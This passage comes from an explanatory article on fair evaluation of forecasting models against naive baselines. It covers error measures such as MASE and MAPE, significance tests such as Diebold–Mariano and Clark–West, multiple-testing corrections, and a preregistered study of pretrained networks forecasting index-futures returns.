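It also helps to fix the choices in writing before forecasting. Ebrahim and colleagues froze their methods, measures and tests on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecast, and recorded later additions as departures from the plan. If there must be many candidates, *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) has a useful protocol, although it is about improving the instructions given to a language model. The researchers divide their data into three parts. They consult the first in every round of selection and never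 use the second for any decision, so the gap between the two scores measures how far the selection has overfitted. They use the third part, which comes from after every model's training cutoff, only once, for the final evaluation.

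## Choosing the error measure

Even when a model and a baseline get the same data, timing and tuning effort, the choice of error measure can decide which one comes out ahead. A common first check is to plot one-step forecasts as a line over the actual series, but almost any method looks accurate on this chart if the series is close to a random walk. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines instead of the vertical gap, which is the error. Suppose a share price falls from 100 to 90 overnight, and the chart shows 250 trading days across 15 centimetres. The last-value line falls one day later, 0.6 millimetres to the right, so the two drops look like one even though the forecast was wrong by 10.

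### Score changes, not levels

The correlation between forecast and actual levels is misleading for the same reason. Let $V$ be the variance of the series over the test period. The last-value forecast has almost the same variance, and on a random walk its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. Two series with equal means and variances have a mean squared difference of $2V(1-r)$, so

$$r = 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{2V}$$

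Over $n$ steps of a random walk with step variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the series is about $n\sigma^2/6$ on average, so the correlation $r$ between the series and a copy shifted by one step is roughly $1-3/n$. For a year of 250 trading days, yesterday's price therefore has a correlation of about 0.99 with today's.

The same copy has an R² of roughly $1-6/n$, measured against the mean of the test period. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) reports R² values from 0.956 to 0.984 for four tree-based models of the closing price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, over 800 trading days. On a random walk of that length, the copy typically scores about 0.99. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, require any model of the next day's S&P 500 close to beat the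 last-value forecast. They list three common causes of inflated results: omitting this baseline, scoring forecasts against smoothed prices, and reporting only the best of many training runs.

Correlation also does not measure bias. A forecast that is always 20 units too high correlates perfectly with the outcomes, and Hewamalage and colleagues give an example in which a heavily overestimating model has a better correlation than a clearly better model.

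The remedy is to subtract the value at the forecast origin from both the forecast and the outcome, then plot the forecast changes against the actual changes. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values, which removes the time axis, but on a long random walk the points still lie close to the diagonal. In a plot of changes, every last-value forecast sits at zero and a model without skill produces a shapeless cloud. The errors themselves stay the same, because the value at the origin cancels:

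$$(y_{T+h}-y_T)-(\hat y_{T+h|T}-y_T)=y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h|T}$$

MAE and MSE therefore need no adjustment, but R² needs a forecast of no change as its reference.

### The mean and the median

Suppose a shop sells none of a product on 60 percent of days and 5 units on the other 40 percent, and each day is independent of the last. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. Raising the forecast slightly above 0 increases the absolute error on 60 percent of days and reduces it by the same amount on 40 percent, so the average gets worse. These effects balance only when half of the outcomes lie on each side of the forecast, so the median gives the lowest average absolute error, while the mean gives the lowest average squared error.

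| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Always 2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Yesterday's sales | 2.4 | 12 |

In this example, always forecasting zero gives a lower absolute error than a model that forecasts the exact mean, and copying yesterday's sales ties with that model. The model's squared error, however, is 40 percent lower than the zero forecast's and half that of copying yesterday's sales. A baseline can therefore win just because of the choice of error measure, as can a model that is the only one trained on the measure used for the ranking.

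The right measure depends on how people will use the forecast. The mean of a total is the sum of the individual means, but this doesn't generally hold for medians. If a shop has ten products, each with median sales of zero and mean sales of 2 units a day, the median forecasts add up to zero although the shop sells 20 units a day on average. Someone who needs a total should therefore forecast means and score squared errors. Absolute error suits a user whose losses grow in proportion to the size of the error, at the same rate whether the forecast is too high or too low. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Stephan Kolassa's argument that a study with several measures needs a separate forecast for each.

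The choice of error measure matters less when the data are plentiful and not very skewed. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 232,200 evaluation instances, the model rankings by absolute and squared error had a correlation of 0.73. The best model and the bottom three, which included the seasonal-naive forecast, had the same rank under both measures, while models in the middle moved by up to three places.

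### MASE and its trap

Averaging errors in euros with errors in kilowatt-hours makes no sense, so researchers studying many series first divide each series' errors by a measure of its scale. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for this purpose.

1. Find the average size of the one-step changes in the fitting data. This is the in-sample error of the last-value forecast.
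2. Divide the size of each test error by that average.
3. Average the results.

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|e_i|}{Q}, \qquad Q=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|$$

In the earlier example of quarterly sales, the first year's figures were 20, 24, 21 and 23. The changes between quarters have sizes 4, 3 and 2, so their mean is $Q=3$. With rolling origins, dividing by $Q$ turns the fitted model's MAE of 3.5 into a MASE of 1.17, and the last-value forecast's 3.25 into 1.08.

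Hyndman and Koehler wanted an error measure that works on ordinary data. Two of their examples, monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant, contain exact zeros, and several popular measures were infinite or undefined on them. Their measure, MASE, is infinite or undefined only if every value in the fitting data is the same.

The trap is to read a MASE above 1 as worse than the last-value forecast. $Q$ measures one-step errors, but the test may look much further ahead. On a random walk, the last-value forecast's error grows with $\sqrt h$, so over a 24-step forecast it averages this many times its one-step error:

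$$\frac{\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt{24}}{24}\approx 3.4$$

The baseline thus has a MASE of about 3.4, measured in units of its own one-step error, and a model with a MASE of 2.7 has about 20 percent less error than the baseline. Over 512 steps, the baseline's MASE would be about 15. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) use MASE, among other measures, for horizons of up to that length in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*

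The opposite mistake is also possible, because a score below 1 is easy to get on asset returns. $Q$ also depends on how volatile the past was, so if changes double in size during the test period, every method's MASE roughly doubles.

The error ratio avoids these problems because both its errors come from the same horizon and origins. If a study gives the MASE of both methods on one series, dividing one by the other gives the ratio, since $Q$ cancels. Hewamalage and colleagues mention another fix, computing $Q$ from in-sample forecasts over the full horizon, but warn that it is harder to implement and interpret.

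Hyndman and Koehler point out that the ratio needs several test forecasts per series, because with only one the baseline's error may be close to zero. Dividing each error by the baseline's error at the same moment and then averaging is much worse, since a single near-perfect baseline forecast produces a huge ratio. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, a model with an MAE of 0.41 had an average ratio of 0.25, while a model with a slightly lower MAE had one of 4.46. The first model's ratio was so low because its series zigzagged so much that the last value was a very poor forecast.

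### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each absolute error by the actual value. A single day with zero sales makes it infinite, and a day with one sale and a forecast of three has an error of 200 percent. MAPE also favours forecasts that are too low, because a forecast of zero is never wrong by more than 100 percent, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give the example of a series whose values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 gives the smallest average absolute error, 10, and a MAPE of 44 percent. A forecast of 22 has a larger average absolute error, 11.6, but a lower MAPE, 38 percent.

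They also compared several measures on monthly sales forecasts for 412 series from a consumer-goods manufacturer, to see whether experts had improved a statistical system's forecasts by adjusting them.

| Measure | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1.00 | 0.90 |

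The experts made the forecasts worse by MAPE but better by the other three measures. The MAPE result came largely from months with low sales, when a modest error is a very large percentage of actual sales.

The symmetric MAPE divides by the average size of the forecast and the actual value, which doesn't solve this problem because both can be near zero. The weighted version (WAPE) divides the total error by the total of the actual values, which is much safer for sales. It still needs a scale with a true zero, which rules out temperatures in Celsius, and on a strongly growing series the errors from the latest and largest values dominate it. Percentage errors on a price level can look misleadingly small. A random forest had a MAPE of 0.785 percent on SPY's closing price, but a broad share index often moves by that much in a day.

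*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, ranked the pretrained network Sundial second by RMSE and seventh by MAPE on data recorded every six minutes, while Toto's ranks were the reverse. These results probably come from just one dataset, so they show how far the choice of measure can move a ranking but not how often it does.

### Averaging over many series

Suppose a model halves the baseline's error on a fast-selling product, from 100 to 50, and doubles it on a slow one, from 1 to 2.

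| Summary | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average errors | 52/101 = 0.51 | The model is 49% better |
| Average of the ratios | (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 | The model is 25% worse |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | $\sqrt{0.5\times2}=1$ | A tie |

Averaging the ratios of model error to baseline error across series favours the baseline. If the model's error is twice the baseline's on one series and half on another, the average ratio is 1.25. It is also 1.25 with the roles reversed, so each method looks worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE has this bias when averaged over many series. They recommend calculating the ratio of the two methods' MAEs for each series at the same horizon, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts. Exponentiating the result gives a weighted geometric mean, which in their view works well with more than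 about five forecasts per series.

A near-perfect score on one series can distort a geometric mean. If a model's error is 1.2 times the baseline's on nine series and 0.01 times on the tenth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.74, and the model seems 26 percent better than a baseline that beat it on nine of the ten series. The tenth series may be a constant line that the model happened to reproduce. Shchur and colleagues limit the distortion by restricting every ratio to between 0.01 and 100, though that would not change this example. Reporting the share of series on which the model wins also helps, but this win rate does not reflect the size of the wins and, when it covers all pairs of models, changes whenever a new model joins the comparison. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) reports both a win rate and a skill score based on the geometric mean, with the last-value forecast as the reference.

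The ratio of average errors suits a retailer who loses the same amount on every unit of forecast error, because it measures the total saving. Fast-selling products dominate the ratio, and it is meaningless for series measured in different units.

Whether researchers measure errors on totals or on individual series can matter more than the error formula. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, forecast monthly spending on a marketplace for technical field work. Their baseline repeats the value from the same month last year, adjusted for recent momentum. On the market total, it ranked second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better than it. On 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. When the comparison used the same 19 methods and forecast origins at both levels, the baseline still fell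 from second on the total to 17th on individual customers.

In a typical month, the total moved by 7 percent of its average, while the median customer's spending moved by 32 percent. Individual customers' rises and falls largely cancel in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. On the M5 retail data, a baseline of the same form came first on the total and last on individual series. A result at one level therefore can't support a claim about the other.

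Islam and Mohammed's customer-level results also depended on the error measure. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had a better average RMSSE (the squared-error version of MASE) than the baseline, at 0.91 against 1.09, but its absolute error pooled over all customers and months was significantly worse. The plain seasonal-naive forecast had an average RMSSE of 1.10 but a median of 0.83, because a minority of customers with very large errors raised the average.

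### When a few errors decide the score

A few extreme days can dominate the score of a single series in the same way. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the largest 1 percent account for about 36 percent of the total squared error, compared with 8 percent for normal errors. In a test of 500 forecasts, five would then typically account for more than a third of the MSE. For absolute error, the share is about 8 percent with the Student-t distribution and 4 percent with the normal.

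*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) points out that squaring an error halves its tail exponent $\alpha$. Errors with $\alpha=3$ have finite variance, but their squares have $\alpha=1.5$ and infinite variance. The MSE therefore converges slowly, and halving its uncertainty takes about eight times as many forecasts, instead of the usual four times. *TailedTS* (2026) found heavy-tailed residuals in four widely used datasets, on electricity use, road traffic, air quality and weather, so this problem isn't rare.

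A measure that gives less weight to extreme errors makes the score more stable, but it also changes which method looks better. Davydenko and Fildes compare method A, whose errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, with method B, whose errors are normal with the same variance of 3. They calculate the geometric mean of the error ratios as 0.69, and the other rows of the table follow from the same two distributions.

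| Measure | A's error divided by B's |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean of absolute errors | 0.69 |
| Median absolute error | 0.65 |

The less weight a measure gives to large errors, the better A looks. But A misses by more than 5.2 (three standard deviations) about five times as often as B. If such a miss overloads a power line, B is the better method. The last-value forecast tends to resemble A on a series that barely moves between occasional jumps, so medians and geometric means make it look better than it is.

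Trimming, which means dropping the largest errors before averaging, has the same drawback. It is reasonable if a spike came from a meter fault, but if it came from a heatwave, the trimmed score leaves out the days when a utility most needs the forecast. Davydenko and Fildes add that trimming biases any average of a lopsided distribution, such as that of percentage errors. They trim only the logarithms of the ratios, which are closer to symmetric.

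A good compromise is to keep the full average but check how much it depends on a few points. The analyst can remove the five time steps with the largest errors from both methods' results and recompute the error ratio. If the winner changes, the test is too short to support a conclusion about squared error. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, recommend examining the distribution of errors across test windows, because a few windows with outliers or sudden shifts can differ greatly from the rest. They argue that a large error in such a window may reflect irregular data rather than a poor model. The baseline's error in the same window helps to show which is the cause.

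Someone who cares mainly about extremes can score them separately. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) does this for values below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of historical data. Errors on these values were generally larger than the full-sample RMSE, and three forecasts performed similarly on unusually warm water but differed more on unusually cold water.

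Selecting cases by their outcome can bias the score, though. In the sales example, if the analyst scores only the days with 5 sales, a forecast of 5 every day is perfect. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) warns against this bias and groups cases by the forecast instead. Another option is to forecast a high quantile, such as the level that sales will exceed on only one day in ten, and score it with the pinball loss. At that quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit below it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this loss grows only in proportion to the error, so outliers affect it less than squared error. The loss at a high quantile can't be used on a single-number forecast of the mean or median, so the baseline must also forecast a range.

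### Slow and fast sellers

As counts such as daily sales grow, their absolute forecast errors rise but their percentage errors fall. If many customers each have a small, independent chance of buying a product, its sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The table covers two products with constant average sales and shows, for each, the lowest possible absolute error and the error from copying yesterday's sales.

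| Average sales per day | Lowest possible MAE | As a share of sales | MAE of the last-value forecast | Lowest possible error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8% | 11.3 | 0.71 |

Tichy and colleagues therefore call an error of about 70 percent excellent for a product that sells once a day, and an error of 20 percent disappointing for one that sells 100 a day. To show how easily people misread such figures, they built an artificial forecast for the M5 data that was equally good for every product. In one food department, the MAE was 0.90 and the percentage error was 37 percent. In one hobby department, the MAE was 0.24 and the percentage error was 77 percent. A manager would try to improve the food forecasts after looking at the MAE, or the hobby forecasts after looking at the percentage error, although neither department had a problem.

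Their remedy is to sort forecasts into buckets by predicted sales, usually five for every tenfold increase, and compare the error in each bucket with the Poisson minimum. The minimum is only a benchmark. Bathroom tiles, for instance, sell in large batches, so their sales vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows, while empty shelves hide part of the demand, so sales look steadier than demand really is.

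Dividing a model's absolute error by that of the last-value forecast removes most of the scaling problem without buckets. The lowest possible ratio is between about 0.70 and 0.75 for products that sell at least one unit a day. For slower sellers it ranges from 0.5 to 0.83, because the median forecast jumps from one whole number to the next. When demand is steady and Poisson, no forecast can cut the last-value forecast's absolute error on a fast seller by more than about 30 percent, so a model with a ratio of 0.75 on such a product has almost no room to improve.

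## Testing whether the difference is more than chance

An error ratio below 1 can come from luck even when the data, timing and error measure are fair. For example, a noisy copy of the last value wins about a third of short tests on a random walk. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each forecast, the analyst subtracts the model's loss (its squared or absolute error) from the baseline's. The result is the loss difference $d_t$, which is positive when the model did better. The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

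$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/n}}, \qquad V=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is the horizon, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences, and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. If the two methods are equally accurate and $n$ is large, the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Using differences helps because a week that is hard to forecast raises both methods' errors, and subtracting removes the shared part.

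In the quarterly sales example, the last-value forecast had squared errors of 4, 1, 64 and 4, and the fitted model had 9, 9, 25 and 9. Subtracting the model's errors from the baseline's gives −5, −8, 39 and −5. These differences average 5.25 with a standard error of 11.3, and dividing the first by the second gives a test statistic of 0.47. With only four forecasts, the statistic would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about two times in three, so the model's 29 percent lower squared error is little evidence that it forecasts better.

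That calculation includes a small-sample correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. As *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) describes it, the analyst multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. One step ahead, this is the ordinary paired t-test. With 60 monthly forecasts at a horizon of 12 months, the correction lowers the statistic by 19 percent.

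The test can fail when rare events account for most of the loss. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecast intervals that outcomes should almost never leave. A narrower interval scores better on every day without a miss, so in a short sample it can look better because the misses haven't happened yet. In a simulation with 250 forecasts and intervals meant to miss 1 percent of outcomes, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the narrower interval in 12 percent of samples. With so few misses likely, no valid test has much power, and the only real remedy is a longer test period.

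### Overlapping forecasts contain less evidence

Suppose an analyst makes a 30-day-ahead forecast every day for 1,000 days. Forecasts from neighbouring days share 29 of their 30 days, so one crash causes errors in 30 forecasts in a row. The 1,000 forecasts cover only about 33 non-overlapping periods.

The covariances in the formula for $V$ account for this overlap. On a random walk, the last-value errors of forecasts made $k$ days apart have a correlation of $1-k/30$. The loss differences have nearly the same correlation if the model's forecast changes vary slowly from day to day, and the variance of their average is then 30 times as large as for independent forecasts. If the model's forecast changes are unrelated from one day to the next, the overlap increases the variance much less, but 33 is the safer number to assume.

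Software often corrects for only part of the overlap. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) uses the common Newey–West method, which gives less weight to covariances at longer lags. It sets the number of lags from the sample size alone, as $4(n/100)^{2/9}$ rounded down. That gives 6 lags for 1,000 forecasts, but a 30-day horizon needs 29. The table shows how often a 5 percent test would falsely indicate a difference between equally accurate methods in the slow-moving case, if the analyst knew the true covariances.

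| Correction for overlap | Variance relative to independent forecasts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 72% |
| 6 lags, declining weights | 6.5 | 36% |
| 29 lags, declining weights | 20 | 11% |
| 29 lags, equal weights | 30 | 5% |

In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariances, which adds error. Equal weights can also make the estimated variance negative. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often at long horizons in small samples, and the test then gives no result. Stopping at $h-1$ lags also assumes ideal forecasts. For real forecasts, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that a more general estimator tends to give a larger variance and a smaller test statistic.

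The choice of variance estimator can greatly change a test's false alarm rate. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, simulated 144 monthly forecasts of an unpredictable series and ran a test of predictability that should have given a false alarm 10 percent of the time. With one widely used automatic variance estimator, the false alarm rate was 12 percent at a 6-month horizon and 31 percent at 36 months. With an estimator designed for overlapping data, it stayed between 9 and 11 percent.

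A simple check is to keep only every 30th origin and run an ordinary paired t-test on the 33 remaining differences. If the result changes when the analyst starts from a different day, the evidence is weak.

### Block bootstrap intervals

An interval for the error ratio is usually more useful than a test result, because it also shows how large the gain might be. A bootstrap builds one by resampling the forecasts the analyst already has:

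1. Divide the forecast origins into blocks of consecutive dates, each at least as long as the horizon.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as long as the original. Keep the model's and the baseline's errors from each origin together.
3. Compute the error ratio for this sample.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the ratios is the interval.

If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. Drawing single origins instead of blocks would break up the overlap and make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that an uncorrected test gives false alarms. Even with blocks, the interval will probably be somewhat too narrow because there are only 33 periods.

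Analysts comparing forecasts across many series should resample dates and keep all the series for each date together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's exchange-rate data have only one forecast origin, so this is impossible there, and resampling the currencies instead would wrongly treat them as independent.

### When the model contains the baseline

Many fitted models reduce to the last-value forecast if their coefficients are zero. For example, a regression might forecast the change in an exchange rate from the gap between two countries' interest rates. With coefficients of zero, it forecasts no change. Statisticians say that the regression nests the last-value forecast.

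Let $y$ be the actual change from the forecast origin and $g$ the change that the model forecasts. The loss difference in squared error is

$$y^2-(y-g)^2=2yg-g^2$$

If nothing can predict $y$, the first term averages zero and estimation error keeps $g^2$ above zero, so the larger model should have the higher squared error. Clark and West simulated this case with 120 months of fitting data and 144 forecasts, and the no-change forecast had the lower squared error in 90.3 percent of the simulations. A Diebold–Mariano test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent gave false alarms in only 0.3 percent, so it would also miss many models that do predict $y$.

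Their adjustment adds $g^2$ back, which leaves

$$f=y^2-\left[(y-g)^2-g^2\right]=2yg$$

The adjusted test therefore checks whether actual and forecast changes tend to go in the same direction, with more weight on large changes. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) extends the test to cases where the smaller model is something other than the last value. The analyst replaces $g^2$ with the squared difference between the two models' forecasts, then tests whether $f$ averages more than zero. A t-statistic above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level. Across 48 sets of simulations, a test designed to have a 10 percent false-alarm rate had a median rate of 8 percent with the adjustment and 0.8 percent without it.

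Their 2004 paper applied the test to monthly exchange rates against the US dollar, using the interest-rate gap as the predictor.

| Currency | Squared error, last value | Squared error, model | t-statistic, unadjusted | t-statistic, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 2.36 | 2.32 | 0.54 | 1.78 |
| Japanese yen | 11.32 | 11.55 | −0.52 | 1.24 |
| Swiss franc | 12.27 | 12.33 | −0.13 | 1.88 |
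| British pound | 9.73 | 10.16 | −1.27 | 0.03 |

The Swiss franc model passes the adjusted test but has a higher error than the last value. Its forecast changes had a correlation $r$ of about 0.13 with the actual changes and a relative size $s$ of about 0.28. A forecast beats the last value only if $s<2r$, and here $s$ was slightly above the limit of about 0.26. With hindsight, cutting every forecast change roughly in half would have given a squared error 1.7 percent below the last value's.

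So the adjusted test shows a researcher whether interest rates contain any information about later exchange rates. A company that has to buy francs next month needs to know whether this model's forecasts are more accurate than the last value, and the Swiss results give it no reason to use the model as it stands. These two questions often have different answers. When Clark and West simulated a real link between interest rates and exchange rates, with 240 forecasts, the last value had the lower squared error in 47 percent of simulations, while the adjusted test detected the link in 61 percent. With 1,200 forecasts, the figures were 33 and 98 percent.

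Todd Clark gave the same advice in a software forum thread, *Clark-McCracken test*, saying that if the smaller model is true, it should be more accurate in a finite sample and forecasters should use it. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) likewise separates tests of models with their true coefficients from tests of forecasts made with limited data. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe a method for each. The method for forecasts made with limited data, by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, treats estimation error as part of the forecasting method. For the company's question, the analyst can therefore refit on a window of fixed length and test the raw loss differences.

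Pretrained forecasters estimate nothing on the series being forecast, so the right test for them is the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test, without the adjustment. For less clear cases, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Analysts can use their test without first checking whether the models overlap.

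### How many forecasts a test needs

A test can miss a real difference if it uses too few forecasts. Suppose a model's forecast changes have the ideal size, $s=r$, so that its squared error is $1-r^2$ times that of the last-value forecast. The table shows how many independent one-step forecasts a one-sided 5 percent test needs for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, assuming normally distributed changes.

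| Correlation $r$ | Cut in squared error | Forecasts needed, Clark–West | Forecasts needed, Diebold–Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 620 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 160 | 610 |

Showing that a forecast is more accurate takes about four times as many observations as showing that it contains some information. At a correlation of 0.05, the first takes about 40 years of daily data and the second takes ten. A non-significant result on two years of daily returns is therefore expected even if the model is useful. Unless the analyst reports the smallest effect the test could have found, readers can't tell whether the model is useless or the test was too short.

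### Trying many models

Testing more models against the baseline makes it more likely that at least one will look better by chance. If 20 models are no better than the baseline and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes a test at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. With 60 models it is 95 percent. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, uses the term data snooping for reusing one dataset to choose among models, and considers it almost unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one history to test on. Choosing the start of the test period after seeing the results is also data snooping.

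The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of models. It guards against false positives but can miss real differences, especially when the models' results are correlated, as they are when all are compared with the same baseline. The lecture slides *Technical Trading* (2014) list several alternatives, including White's Reality Check, the test of superior predictive ability and control of the false discovery rate.

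The test of superior predictive ability (SPA) checks whether any model beats the baseline. Peter Reinhard Hansen, a different Hansen from the one who averaged fitted and random-walk forecasts, published it in 2005 as an improvement on White's test. The analyst divides each model's average gain over the baseline by its standard error and keeps the largest value, or zero if no model beat the baseline. A block bootstrap estimates how large this maximum would be by chance. Each resample uses the same dates for all models, which preserves the links between their results. The p-value is the share of resamples with a maximum at least as large as the observed one. White's test doesn't divide by the standard error, so one very erratic model can dominate it. Adding poor models to the comparison also weakens White's test more than it weakens SPA.

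Controlling the false discovery rate suits an analyst who wants a list of good models and can accept a few mistakes. This aims to keep the expected share of false wins on the list below a limit such as 5 percent. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05\,i/m$. The list includes every model up to the last one whose p-value is at or below this cutoff.

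Suppose ten models have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.04, and five above 0.1. Without correction, five models beat the baseline. The Bonferroni limit of 0.005 leaves one. Under the false discovery procedure, the limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so three models pass. These corrections must all count every model the analyst tried, including the ones left out of the report.

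### A test on share-index futures

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) combines most of these safeguards. It covers futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) on two US share indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Five pretrained networks (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) used the last 400 one-minute values to forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Each network received the data in four forms: prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and a "volume clock" that advances with trading activity instead of time. Five networks, four horizons, four inputs and two markets make 160 settings.

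Upadhyay froze the analysis plan on 2 November 2026 and recorded its digital fingerprint so that any later change would be detectable. Development used data up to the end of 2024. The blind data ran from January 2025 to spring 2026, with 333 trading days for the Nasdaq contract and 316 for the S&P. Upadhyay opened them once, on 4 November, about five hours after locking the main tests and the code. A network counted as beating the no-change forecast only if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5 percent lower and the whole 95 percent interval for the error ratio was below 1. Upadhyay computed the intervals by resampling whole trading days.

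None of the 160 settings passed. The lowest ratio was about 1.007, every interval was entirely above 1, and the SPA test gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets because no model had a positive gain. None of 120 settings passed on a further 39 days from September and October 2026.

The no-change forecast had a slight timing advantage because it started from the first trade of the current minute, while the networks' data ended with the last trade of the previous minute. The two prices were equal at only 26 percent of the Nasdaq forecast origins. After an outside review, Upadhyay rescored all 160 settings with the no-change forecast starting from the earlier price, and the lowest ratio rose only from 1.0073 to 1.0075.

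**A random walk inflates the within-day rank correlation.** This was one of the measures that made the same forecasts look good. It ranks each day's forecasts and outcomes, correlates the two rankings, and averages the correlation over all days. On the development data at 30 minutes, Kronos, a network trained on financial prices, scored +0.188, although its absolute error was 1.72 times that of a no-change forecast. A trivial rule that always forecasts a return to the average of the last 400 minutes scored +0.348 at 30 minutes and +0.604 at 120 minutes.

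The score is positive even on a random walk. Suppose a day has only two forecast origins, and the rule forecasts the larger rise from the lower price. If the price rose between the two origins, the first price was lower and a rise followed, while the move after the second origin averages zero. If the price fell, the first price was higher and a fall followed. In both cases the rule appears to rank the moves correctly, because the score compares the first price with the second, which was not yet known when the first forecast was made. Upadhyay's formula gives the average covariance for a similar rule with $n$ origins as $\sigma^2(n-1)/(2n)$.

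Upadhyay then gave every real one-minute return a random sign, which kept the sizes of the moves but removed any pattern in their direction. On this data the trivial rule still scored +0.331 at 30 minutes, about 95 percent of its score on the real data. When Upadhyay pooled all the origins instead of ranking within days, the rule's correlation was −0.026. An analyst can apply the random-sign check to any measure of direction.

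One of the plan's predictions did come true. In forecasting the size of price moves over 5 minutes, Moirai 2.0 had an error 2.9 percent below that of HAR, a standard volatility model, on the Nasdaq contract and 1.9 percent below on the S&P. But Upadhyay had already divided the input returns by a running average of recent volatility. Used alone as a forecast, that average beat HAR by 4.5 and 3.2 percent. The network was significantly worse than this average, so its gain over HAR came from the input. When a network receives processed data, the processing step itself should be one of the baselines.

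A test of daily forecasts shows why the number of attempts matters. On the blind Nasdaq data, Kronos's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's returns, with a p-value of 0.015. Trading on their direction earned \$4,682, compared with \$13,587 from always betting on a rise. On the later data, the correlation disappeared. The forecasts for the S&P contract passed both criteria on the later data, with a p-value of 0.004. Upadhyay reports this result but doesn't claim it as a finding, because it was one of four such checks and came after the main test had failed.

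To measure what the study could have detected, Upadhyay planted a signal in artificial series. The series used real move sizes, but each one-minute move repeated the direction of the previous one with a chosen probability. Detection required a lower absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significant Diebold–Mariano test on squared error and a significant rank correlation. The table shows how many of 11 runs, with 2,000 forecasts each, met all three conditions. The ridge regression is a small fitted model trained on series with the same kind of signal.

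| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating direction | Forecaster that knows the process | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
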